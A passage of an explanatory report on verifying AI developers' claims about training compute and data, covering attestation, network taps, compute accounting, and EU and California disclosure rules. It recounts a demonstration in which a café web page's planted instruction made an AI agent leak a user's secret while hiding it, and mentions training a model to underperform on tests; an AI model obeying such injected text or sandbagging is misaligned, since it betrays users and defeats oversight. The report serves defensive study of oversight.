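Some of the mistakes came from missing evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten web pages mentioned it, and all three models answered "no". Another was whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would rise above a certain level in 2025. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models again answered "no". In both cases the models treated a lack of evidence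 that something had happened as evidence that it hadn't, and a judge who did the same with AI incidents would favor the companies that hid them best.

In other cases the models had the right evidence but read it too strictly. One bet depended on whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health programme. The models found figures pointing to a larger cut, but all three answered "no" because no page explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law.

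Kota suggests letting the models settle only the questions on which they all agree with high confidence, and leaving the rest to people. The models agreed in this way on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those. UMA's own AI system can also answer "Too Early" when it lacks evidence. These precautions are sensible, and current models would probably do better than those in Kota's test, which were small or old by the standards of late 2026. But even a better model can't use evidence that nobody has published. Caldarelli makes the same point about AI oracles in general, which can filter and compare their sources but still depend on outside information that they can't verify.

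### Disputes about facts that outsiders can't see

Peterson and colleagues describe an attack that works even when every challenger is honest. Serena sets up a bet, appoints herself as its reporter and names her website as the official source. She reports answer A but makes her website show B. Honest token holders check the website and successfully challenge her. She then changes the website to show A, so the new provisional answer, B, looks wrong and other honest people challenge it. Some of the honest challengers will lose money however the dispute ends. Peterson and colleagues can only advise people to watch for suspicious sources and warn others about them. An AI developer that reports on its own training runs is in much the same position as Serena, because it supplies both the answer and the records that people would use to check it. A log would at least stop the developer from changing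 its records during a dispute.

Suppose the invented lab posts a bond of $10 million behind its figure of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and anyone may challenge it on Augur's terms. A challenger who wins makes a 50% profit, and one who loses forfeits the whole stake. If *q* is the chance of winning, challenging pays on average only if 0.5 × *q* is greater than 1 − *q*, so *q* must be above two-thirds. A rival company might suspect that the figure is too low for such a capable model, but it would rarely be that confident. An engineer who worked on the run may know that the figure is false, but must still be more than two-thirds sure that the judges will agree. The judges would have only the engineer's word to weigh against a set of company records that fit the false figure.

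A larger bond means the company loses more if the judges rule against it, but it doesn't help them decide who is right. The same is true of a fine, which is in effect a bond paid afterwards. Augur and UMA can correct a false football score because the challenger and the judges can both look up the match. But usually only the company can see the number of operations in a training run, the contents of a private dataset or the number of incidents that staff dealt with quietly. A system of challenges could correct false reports about these only if outsiders had evidence to check, such as meter readings, chip records or inspection results.

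## Hardware that signs its own measurements

In all the examples so far, an employee of the invented lab could change the compute figure before anyone signed it. To prevent this, the chips could count their own operations and sign the count immediately. An employee who then changed 3.6 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^24 would invalidate the signature, and couldn't produce a new one without the chip's key. Manufacturers already sell servers and cameras that sign statements in this way. Readers then have to trust the people who make, guard and install the device instead of the employee.

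### How a chip proves what software it runs

*Remote attestation* lets someone at a distance check which software a computer is running. It depends on a private key inside the chip, which should never leave it. The chip's manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general procedure. If a regulator wanted to confirm that a lab's server was running an approved program for counting operations, it could go like this:

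1. When the server starts, a small program in permanent memory hashes the next program in line, the bootloader, before starting it. This hash is a *measurement*.
2. The bootloader measures the operating system in the same way, and the operating system measures the counting program. No program measures itself, so an altered program can't pass off the original's hash as its own.
3. The regulator sends a new random number. The chip signs the measurements together with this number, which stops the lab from reusing a statement from before it changed the software.
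4. The regulator checks the chip's signature, and then the manufacturer's signature on the certificate.
5. The regulator compares the measurements with the hashes of the approved programs.

If the lab has changed one character of the counting program, the last step fails. But the procedure only identifies the program, so every check still passes if the approved version counts wrongly. Nothing measures the first program in the chain either, so the regulator has to trust the manufacturer's account of it.

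An administrator could also let the counting program pass the check and then alter its results in the computer's memory. To prevent this, the program can run in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. The sealed hardware that the oracle Town Crier uses to fetch web pages is one example. Cloud customers can rent servers with TEEs, and some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, support them. Shiina and colleagues point out that a TEE doesn't restrict what the software inside it sends out or writes to disk, so somebody still has to examine the software.

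### Signed receipts for each workload

Existing attestation can show which program a server loaded, but a regulator also wants to know how much work the chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor, called a *guarantee processor*, to each AI chip or small group of chips. All data going in or out would pass through it. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both processors and wipe their secret keys if anyone tried to open it. Owners could set it to destroy the AI chip as well.

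The guarantee processor would sign a *receipt* for each piece of work, stating what data the chip processed and how many operations it used. The receipt would travel with the result to the next chip, whose guarantee processor would add its own. Suppose the invented lab spread its run evenly over 20,000 chips:

```
receipt from each chip:     1.8 × 10^21 FLOP towards this model
all 20,000 receipts:        3.6 × 10^25 FLOP towards this model
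statement to regulator:     this model took more than 10^25 FLOP
```

The processors would do the addition themselves, so the regulator could learn that the model was over the threshold without seeing the exact figure or the training method. Receipts could also contain hashes of the training data. Inspectors could look for undeclared runs by comparing a cluster's total receipts with its capacity.

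The addition is difficult because chips pass intermediate results back and forth, so the processors have to trace where each operation went to avoid counting it twice. Work done elsewhere could also go uncounted. For example, a file labelled as training data might contain a model that other chips had already partly trained. Petrie and colleagues think such problems are probably solvable.

Petrie and colleagues proposed a design, and they expected its high physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years to develop. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Early versions might rely on ordinary locks, seals and cameras, with a modified network card doing the guarantee processor's job for a whole server. Petrie and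 colleagues designed the full system to withstand hostile states, but they note that less secure versions could help a government regulate companies at home.

### Recording the traffic outside the chip

Another approach is to treat the AI chips as untrustworthy and record what goes in and out of them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sketches such a system for a treaty between rival states. Cankaya doubts that two rivals could ever agree to trust the same advanced chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust,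 and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya's system would instead use *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. A tap on the link between a group of AI chips and the outside world would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The company would keep the traffic or be able to reproduce it. It would also receive a copy of the tap's output, so it could recompute the hashes and confirm the tap wasn't leaking the company's secrets.

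Later, the inspectors would choose some of the hashes at random. The company would have to feed the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre. If it couldn't produce the traffic, or the traffic didn't match the hash, it would fail the check. At least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, would rerun the work and compare results, and no result could leave until they agreed. If 1% of the company's records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, however many records there were.

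As in an election audit, the commitment comes before the sample. But a county hashes its own file of votes. Here, a device that the company doesn't control would make the commitment, so the company couldn't edit its records before they were hashed.

Most of the parts are ordinary. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. But the complete system does not exist, and Cankaya leaves some basic questions open, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them. A company could also try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines, and nobody has yet developed defences cheap enough to install on a large scale.

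The simplest version of Cankaya's system is also less useful for checking reports of training compute than for monitoring models as they answer users. When a model answers users, their questions and its answers cross the outer link, where a tap can record them fairly easily. During training, the chips mainly exchange huge amounts of data with one another, so inspectors would need either much faster taps inside the cluster or a monitored boundary around all of it.

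### Forcing an entry before data leaves

One existing system, CORDE by Shiina and colleagues, uses hardware and software together to force entries into a log. Its purpose is narrower than checking a company's reports. It logs each release of a user's private data by an AI agent before the release happens. The agent runs inside one TEE and the log inside another. Each entry must state whose data it is, exactly what will leave, who will receive it and why. The agent's software checks that the contents and recipient match the entry before it sends anything.

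In one demonstration, a user gave the agent an invented secret and told the agent not to share it. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address without mentioning it. The agent sent the secret, and its answer to the user gave only the opening hours. But the log contained the full outgoing request, including the secret, so the user could discover the leak and ask for an investigation.

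The reason given in that entry was "execute the model-selected external tool", which would fit almost any request the agent makes. The software can check the recorded contents and recipient against the request it is about to send, but it has nothing to check the reason against. So the hardware supports the contents and recipient recorded in the entry, but not the reason.

The extra security adds little time. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks with and without the log, and the average time rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. Each entry took about 43 milliseconds. The percentage is low partly because the model was slow, so the same delay would be a larger share of a faster agent's running time. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services had a matching entry.

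CORDE's guarantee depends on the TEEs working, their manufacturers doing their part of the attestation honestly, and someone competent having reviewed the software. Shiina and colleagues also assume that the company running the service will avoid any trick that leaves a trace users could find, such as logging a message in a code that only the company can read. The guarantee does not cover leaks through the timing of the computer's operations, or anything that recipients do with the data afterwards.

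### From "this device signed this" to "this is what happened"

Readers can conclude from a device's valid signature that the signed statement is true only if they also believe several things about the device and the people around it.

The first concern is the manufacturer, which could certify a key held outside any chip. Whoever held that key could sign anything and pass every check. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose publishing the design and having experts take apart some of the finished chips to compare them with it. This would help, but Cankaya's example of chemical sabotage suggests that even a thorough inspection could miss something.

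The key must also stay inside the chip. In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that can extract the keys Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the machine to place a small device between its processor and memory. The stolen keys can also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, letting an attacker run AI workloads outside any TEE. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays a description of the attack as cheap and simple. It takes about three minutes, but the attacker must also control the core of the operating system.

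An AI developer that reports on its own data centre already has the access this attack requires, because it owns the machines, controls their operating systems and decides who enters the building. With a stolen key, it could run any software it liked and sign a statement that the approved counting program was running. Regulators would then depend on seals, cameras and inspectors to show that nobody had tampered with the servers. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. TEE.fail suggests that a determined company could also break their protections.

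### The camera that signed a picture it hadn't taken

A device can also sign a false statement without anyone stealing its key. In August 2025, Nikon released software that let owners of its Z6III camera load a digital certificate and sign their photographs under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where images come from. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that let the camera sign image data from elsewhere as if it had just taken the picture. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, Horshack first got the camera to sign an image taken by another camera that had no certificate, and later an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

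The camera, its key and its certificate were all real. The signature correctly showed that Horshack's Z6III had signed the file, but the camera had never photographed the scene in it, a pug in a cockpit.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and later that month announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. The company told users that the credentials on their images could no longer serve as proof of origin (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*). That included honest photographers' pictures, because a signature alone couldn't distinguish them from fakes. If someone found a similar flaw in an AI chip's counting software after two years of use, a regulator might have to throw out all the receipts from that period.

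Revoking the certificates didn't immediately solve the problem either. Cameras that already had one could keep signing photos until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The available checking tools didn't check for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting, so they still accepted the pug image. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted in August 2026 that the signing service was still switched off, almost a year later.

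### What reaches the sensor

Even with the flaw fixed, someone could photograph a screen showing a scene that never happened. The signature would be valid because the camera did take the photograph. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to prevent this by checking that the subject is three-dimensional rather than a flat image. This makes cheating harder, but a scene staged with actors would still pass the check.

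AI chips have a similar limitation. A chip can count its operations correctly even if the lab misdescribes the files being processed. Its measurements also don't show what people do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which may involve the same computation whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

Finally, a device can measure only what passes through it. If the invented lab also had 5,000 ordinary chips in a rented building, the receipts from its sealed chips would not cover a model it trained there. A tap would miss traffic on a cable that goes around it, which is why Cankaya wants constant monitoring of the taps' cabling and of everyone who enters the data centre. For an international agreement, Petrie and colleagues also propose monitoring AI chip factories and keeping a register of all powerful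 AI chips.

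## Checking reported training compute

AI chips don't yet produce signed records of the computation they perform, so a regulator who doubts a compute figure has to look at ordinary records such as training logs, cloud bills and electricity meter readings. The regulator can calculate a compute figure from these records with only simple arithmetic, but the result proves little if the developer wrote all of them.

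### What the EU asks developers to report

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should apply the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Developers should estimate their total training compute before they start the main training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how they worked it out. If it is below, they should keep track of their compute but needn't notify anyone.

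A developer below the threshold generally still has to record its training compute in the model's technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can ask to see. So the invented lab's figure of 8.4 × 10^24 might stay in its own files for years. Logging a hash of those files would stop the lab from lowering the figure later, but not from recording a false one.

The lab has a motive to falsify the figure, because staying below the threshold spares it the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If caught, it could be fined up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information. But somebody has to notice a false figure before the lab can be fined for it, and the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before these powers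 took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Some wrong figures will be honest mistakes. The guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%, so a lab could in good faith report 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.09 × 10^25. Developers also have to decide what to count. If a lab has a model write 100 training examples and uses only the best ten, it should count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly available. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model that the new one learned from. None of this excuses the invented lab, because all of its 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP went into training the model it released.

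### Two ways to estimate compute

The guidelines let developers estimate their compute from the model's design or from the chips they used.

The design method needs the number of *parameters*, the values that training adjusts, and the number of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words in the training text. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

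```
training compute  ≈  6 × parameters × training tokens
```

The hardware method needs the number of chips, how long they ran, their peak speed, and their *utilisation*, the share of that speed they actually achieved:

```
training compute  =  chips × time × peak speed × utilisation
```

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation at 20% to 60% when developers train language models. Chips lose time moving data through memory and waiting for earlier calculations to finish.

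The invented lab trained a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. It used 25 million chip-hours, which is 20,000 chips for about 52 days. Each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and ran at 40% of it. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the two methods give:

```
from the design:   6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13)        =  3.6 × 10^25 FLOP
from the chips:    (25 × 10^6) × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4      =  3.6 × 10^25 FLOP
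```

Real figures rarely match this closely, but they come close. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of almost the same size, the design formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a more detailed calculation 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues report that the design and hardware methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when outsiders must guess some of the inputs.

Estimates of training compute can differ for several reasons. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the design formula should count only those. Chips also run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so taking the wrong peak speed from the data sheet could halve or double the result.

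### Falsifying both estimates together

Suppose the lab wants to report a figure below the threshold. It keeps the true number of parameters, peak speed and utilisation, and changes only two inputs:

| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | 3.5 × 10^12 |
| Chip-hours | 25 million | 5.8 million |
| Compute estimated from the design | 3.6 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Compute estimated from the chips | 3.6 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 |

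The false estimates of training compute agree as closely as the true ones. Agreement between separate measurements is usually good evidence, because separate mistakes would rarely lead to the same number. Here the lab chose both inputs to produce the number it wanted, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the number is correct.

Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend that regulators require both estimates. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten, or a figure that doesn't fit the company's other disclosures, as evidence that the company had broken the rules. Regulators could then ask for the inputs and a more detailed explanation.

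This test would miss even a fairly careless liar. If the lab changed its token count but forgot to change its chip-hours, the two estimates would be 8.4 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^25, a factor of 4.3 apart. That is more than the usual spread but less than half the gap that Erben and colleagues would call implausible. A regulator would do better to question any gap much larger than a factor of two.

Erben and colleagues admit that comparing a company's own figures "would not allow for detection of fraudulent reporting". To check the figures directly, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware. Comparison can still catch honest mistakes, and each extra figure makes a lie harder to keep consistent. For example, a lab that misreported its chip-hours would also have to change the dates of the run, since 20,000 chips use about 5.8 million chip-hours in 12 days. Inspectors could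 check the token count by rerunning parts of the training, or perhaps by asking for a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that the next section explains.

### Records held by the cloud provider

Suppose the lab rented its chips, and the cloud provider tells the regulator it billed the lab for 25 million chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 9 × 10^25 operations. If the lab's figure of 8.4 × 10^24 were right, the chips would have run at only 9% of that speed. Even at 20%, the bottom of the normal range, they would have performed 1.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. The regulator can see that something is wrong without knowing the exact utilisation or the model's design.

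Cloud providers already keep records like these to bill customers and monitor performance. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use them to work out what kind of job a customer was running. A customer who had tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network for weeks was probably training a large model. Data on the traffic between the chips could make the estimate more precise.

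The bill shows only the maximum compute that the lab could have used for this model. The lab might say that 5.8 million chip-hours went into the model and the other 19.2 million into failed experiments, which the guidelines let it leave out. The regulator would then have to ask for evidence of those experiments. The bill still helps, because the lab would have to defend a specific account of 19.2 million chip-hours that it had hoped to keep hidden.

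An independent cloud provider's bill serves much the same purpose as the paper ballots that make a voting system software-independent, because the lab can't edit the provider's accounts the way it can edit its own training logs. The provider could agree to help the lab, but both companies would then have to falsify their accounts. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. At that rate, the invented run would have cost about $25 million and the reported one about $6 million, so the two companies would need to explain or hide about $19 million in payments.

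This protection disappears when the developer owns the data centre. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the three cloud providers that Erben and colleagues name, all develop their own AI models. When one of them trains a model on its own chips, its cloud division may still record the chip-hours, but the same executives control both sets of records, so comparing them is not an independent check. Financial ties between separate companies can also weaken the evidence, since a provider that has invested in a developer, or depends on it for much of its revenue, has a reason not to check its records too closely.

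A developer can also split a training run among several providers. The invented lab could train on 20,000 chips at one provider for about ten days, then move the partly trained model to another provider and continue there. With five providers, each would supply 5 million chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A regulator would find the whole run only by collecting all five bills and recognising that they belonged together.

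The regulator also faces legal obstacles. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission a right to cloud providers' data, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their providers to send records to the regulator. This would help an honest developer prove its figure, but a dishonest developer could ask only one of its providers for records and not mention the others.

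### Electricity, test scores and employees

When a developer runs its own data centre, the power company may be the closest outside source of useful records. Developers already have to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption. But the hypothetical lab could understate that figure by the same factor as its chip-hours, so the regulator needs readings from a meter that the lab doesn't control.

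Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The real run then used 35 gigawatt-hours, and the reported one would have used about 8. The power company's meter would show the difference if the data centre did nothing else for those 52 days. But if the site had 100,000 busy chips, most of them answering users' questions, the meter would show 175 gigawatt-hours, and the lab could claim that the extra 27 gigawatt-hours were also used to answer questions. Some data centres also generate their own electricity, and a power company can't provide readings for that.

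The regulator could also test the model itself. Models trained with more compute predict unfamiliar text better, and the improvement is regular enough to help forecast their scores on standard tests. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating a model's compute from its scores, and investigating models that score unusually well for the compute reported. Anyone who can use the model can run these tests without seeing the lab's records.

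A fourfold lie would be hard to prove this way, however. The lab could reply that its researchers had found a more efficient training method, which it had to keep secret from competitors. Such improvements do happen, and Erben and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as an example. Additional training after the main run can also greatly improve particular skills with little compute. A developer could even train a model to do badly on the tests, although the model would then be hard to advertise.

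High scores may still matter because the Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. If the invented lab's model met that standard, the Commission could impose the extra duties without proving that the compute figure was false.

Employees at the lab who reserved the chips, monitored the run, or approved the payment may know the true figure. Erben and colleagues want them and staff at cloud providers to have safe, confidential ways to report that a figure is false. But the regulator can't count on anyone coming forward, and one employee may have seen only part of the run. A tip is probably most useful for helping inspectors decide which bills and meters to examine.

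### Making the hours add up

So far the regulator has known that the run took place. Suppose the lab also trained a second model that year, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and did not report it. The regulator now has to test the claim that there were no other large training runs, and has no reported figure to compare with a bill or a meter.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem in two. Inspectors need to account for all the work done in the data centres they know about and to establish that there are no secret ones.

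For known data centres, inspectors can use *compute accounting*. The lab declares everything its chips did, and the declared work has to add up to what the chips could have done. If the lab has 20,000 chips, they provide 175.2 million chip-hours in a year. These invented accounts, in millions of chip-hours, show what happens if the lab hides part of one run and all of another:

| | What the chips did | What the lab declares |
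|---|---|---|
| Training the reported model | 25.0 | 5.8 |
| Training the secret model | 34.7 | 0 |
| Answering users | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Experiments and tests | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Idle or under repair | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| **Total** | **175.2** | **121.3** |

The declared hours fall 53.9 million short, which is 31% of the year's capacity. Even if inspectors don't know that the second model exists, they can see that the lab must explain what its chips were doing in those hours. In effect, compute accounting replaces the claim that there were no other large runs with a list of claims about what the chips did, each of which inspectors can test.

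A lab hiding training compute would be sensible to give a false account of the missing hours, so that its declared total was still correct. If it said that the chips had been idle, a power meter would show otherwise, because busy chips draw much more electricity than idle ones. If it said that it had run more experiments, inspectors could pick some at random and ask the lab to repeat them on computers that both sides trust. Signed workload receipts would make the experiments easier to check, if chips ever produce them.

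It would be harder to catch a lab that exaggerated how long its genuine work took. Suppose it answered every question it declared, but used 60 million chip-hours and reported 90 million. It could repeat any sample correctly and still have 30 million chip-hours left for something else. To detect this, inspectors need to know how efficiently the lab could have done the work and how much power it should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. Another complication is that chips sometimes repeat calculations to save memory. This takes time, but the Commission's guidelines let developers leave it out of their training compute.

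Even a small error in such estimates could leave room for a secret training run. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 4% of this cluster's year. If inspectors overestimate the time needed for the lab's declared work by that much, the lab can fit in a secret run as large as the threshold. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, an error of 0.8% would be enough. Inspectors could therefore use compute accounting to expose a secret run that took up a third of a company's chips, but they would struggle to rule out one just over 10^25 FLOP at a company with a very large cluster.

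Inspectors also have to count the chips correctly. The chipmaker's sales records can help, because the lab doesn't control them, but a lab that designs its own chips may hold those records too.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

Compute accounting can't reveal a training run on chips that the inspectors don't know about. To find such chips, regulators could start by mapping large AI data centres and their owners. Erben and colleagues suggest compiling the map from companies' announcements, chip sellers' reports of large orders, and legally required declarations of big clusters. Cloud providers could also be required to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. That would make it harder for the invented lab to rent chips under another company's name.

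The United States introduced some of these rules in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. That is about 100,000 of the invented lab's chips at peak speed, so the lab wouldn't have had to report its 20,000. Yet those chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would exceed the EU's threshold in about two weeks.

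A developer that took longer to train its model would need far fewer chips. At the same utilisation, about 3,200 chips could perform 10^25 operations in three months, and about 800 could do it in a year. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 3,200 chips would draw 4.5 megawatts, compared with 140 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000. Satellite images might well reveal the larger site by its cooling equipment and power lines. The smaller one could be in an ordinary building, and newer chips would make it smaller still.

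Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for treaties between states that might try hard to hide violations, so they don't want inspectors to depend on any one source of evidence. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use devices: security features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In their view, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and satellite images and public information could supplement all six.

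None of the device layers is ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them until researchers make substantial progress. Taps and sensors can also only be installed at sites that inspectors have already found, so finding hidden sites probably depends more on people. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal employees who are prepared to lie.

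A company would find it harder than a state to hide a data centre. It has to buy chips, electricity and network connections from other businesses, and it can't order its government to keep their records secret. But a regulator can't spy on every company it supervises. Erben and colleagues regard intrusive monitoring as a last resort for high-risk companies that regulators suspect of persistent fraud. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that inspectors don't intrude on smaller ones.

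The choice of threshold therefore affects how well anyone can enforce it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, mainly so that the Commission could concentrate on the most advanced models. This higher threshold would also make secret runs easier to find, since a developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach it in three months. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision, still gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP.

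## Checking statements about training data

A regulator who doubts a compute figure can look for a cloud bill or a meter reading. Training data leaves fewer traces outside the company, because copying text takes little time or resources. The EU and California now require developers to describe their data publicly, but the descriptions can be very general. Researchers have devised tests for whether a model was trained on a particular set of files, but these tests can't show where the files came from.

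### What developers have to publish

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training data, even if it lets people download the model for free. The form to fill in comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). How much a developer must reveal depends on the type of data:

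| Type of data | What the summary must contain |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name of each, with a link if there is one |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer scraped | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
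| Users' data | Whether there is any, and which services it came from |
| Text or images generated by AI | Whether there are any, and which models produced them |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that the developer used. Small companies can list fewer domain names. Developers don't have to list individual works or give the proportions of the training data mix.

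Developers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The largest amount in the middle box is 10,000 times the smallest. Even so, the boxes could make lying harder for the invented lab, which trained on 15 trillion tokens but reported 3.5 trillion to keep its compute figure down. To match that figure, it would also have to publicly tick the middle box instead of the top one.

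If the lab scraped two million websites, it would list about 200,000 of them. The owners of the other 1.8 million couldn't tell from the summary whether the lab had used their pages. The European Commission recommends that developers tell owners who ask, but developers don't have to. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets and reasoned that rights holders who license their work already know about the deal. Its AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, and fine it if not, but won't check whether the developer used a particular work.

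California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires developers to post a "high-level summary" covering twelve points. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. Developers may give the number of data points "in general ranges".

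The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. According to Kris Yotam's wiki page *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, the AI company xAI has challenged the law in court, partly because of such undefined terms. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to comply.

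Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for the EU summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the rule requiring them, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They found four summaries from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that Microsoft may not have intended as one. The Phi-4 document's answer to a question about the use of public data includes the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

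Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents on 242 points. The best, for the Swiss model Apertus, scored 93% for transparency, and Microsoft's scored 33%. But the graders had only the documents, so a high score means a summary is clear and full, not that it is true. The image company Bria scored 87% with a summary that described only licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. Outsiders would need to see Bria's contracts to know whether that description is right.

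### Three claims about one file

Suppose the invented lab gives a regulator a file and says that it contains the model's training data. The regulator might want to know three things:

- *Date*: did the lab have this file by a certain day, and has it left the file unchanged since?
- *Use*: did the lab train the model on this file, and on nothing else?
- *Origin*: did the lab obtain the contents lawfully, and does it describe them correctly?

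A hash in a tamper-evident log shows only that a dataset existed by a certain date. A lab could log the hash of a collection of old encyclopedias, keep the collection for ten years, and train its model on different data.

Some researchers want developers to publish an *AI bill of materials*, a signed list of what went into a model, like the lists of components that software companies produce. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that the list include the versions and hashes of the datasets, the training scripts, the settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The signer would attach the list to the hash of the finished model, so that anyone who downloads the model could confirm that the list belongs to that exact file. This would help companies that build on other people's models, although Tan and colleagues have not yet tested their design.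 But if the developer signs the list, the signature proves only that the developer claims to have used those datasets.

The signature is stronger evidence if it comes from someone who observed the training. In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), a separate platform does the training. The developer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings, but can't run its own code. The platform hashes these files, trains the model, hashes the result and signs a list that links the files to the trained model. In tests, the system reliably detected files that someone had altered afterwards and added almost no time.

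This is good evidence of use if the platform is secure and its operator is honest. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. But their prototype handles only a few simple kinds of model, and a leading lab would be reluctant to train its most valuable model on someone else's platform. The platform also doesn't show where the uploaded files came from.

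### Replaying parts of the training

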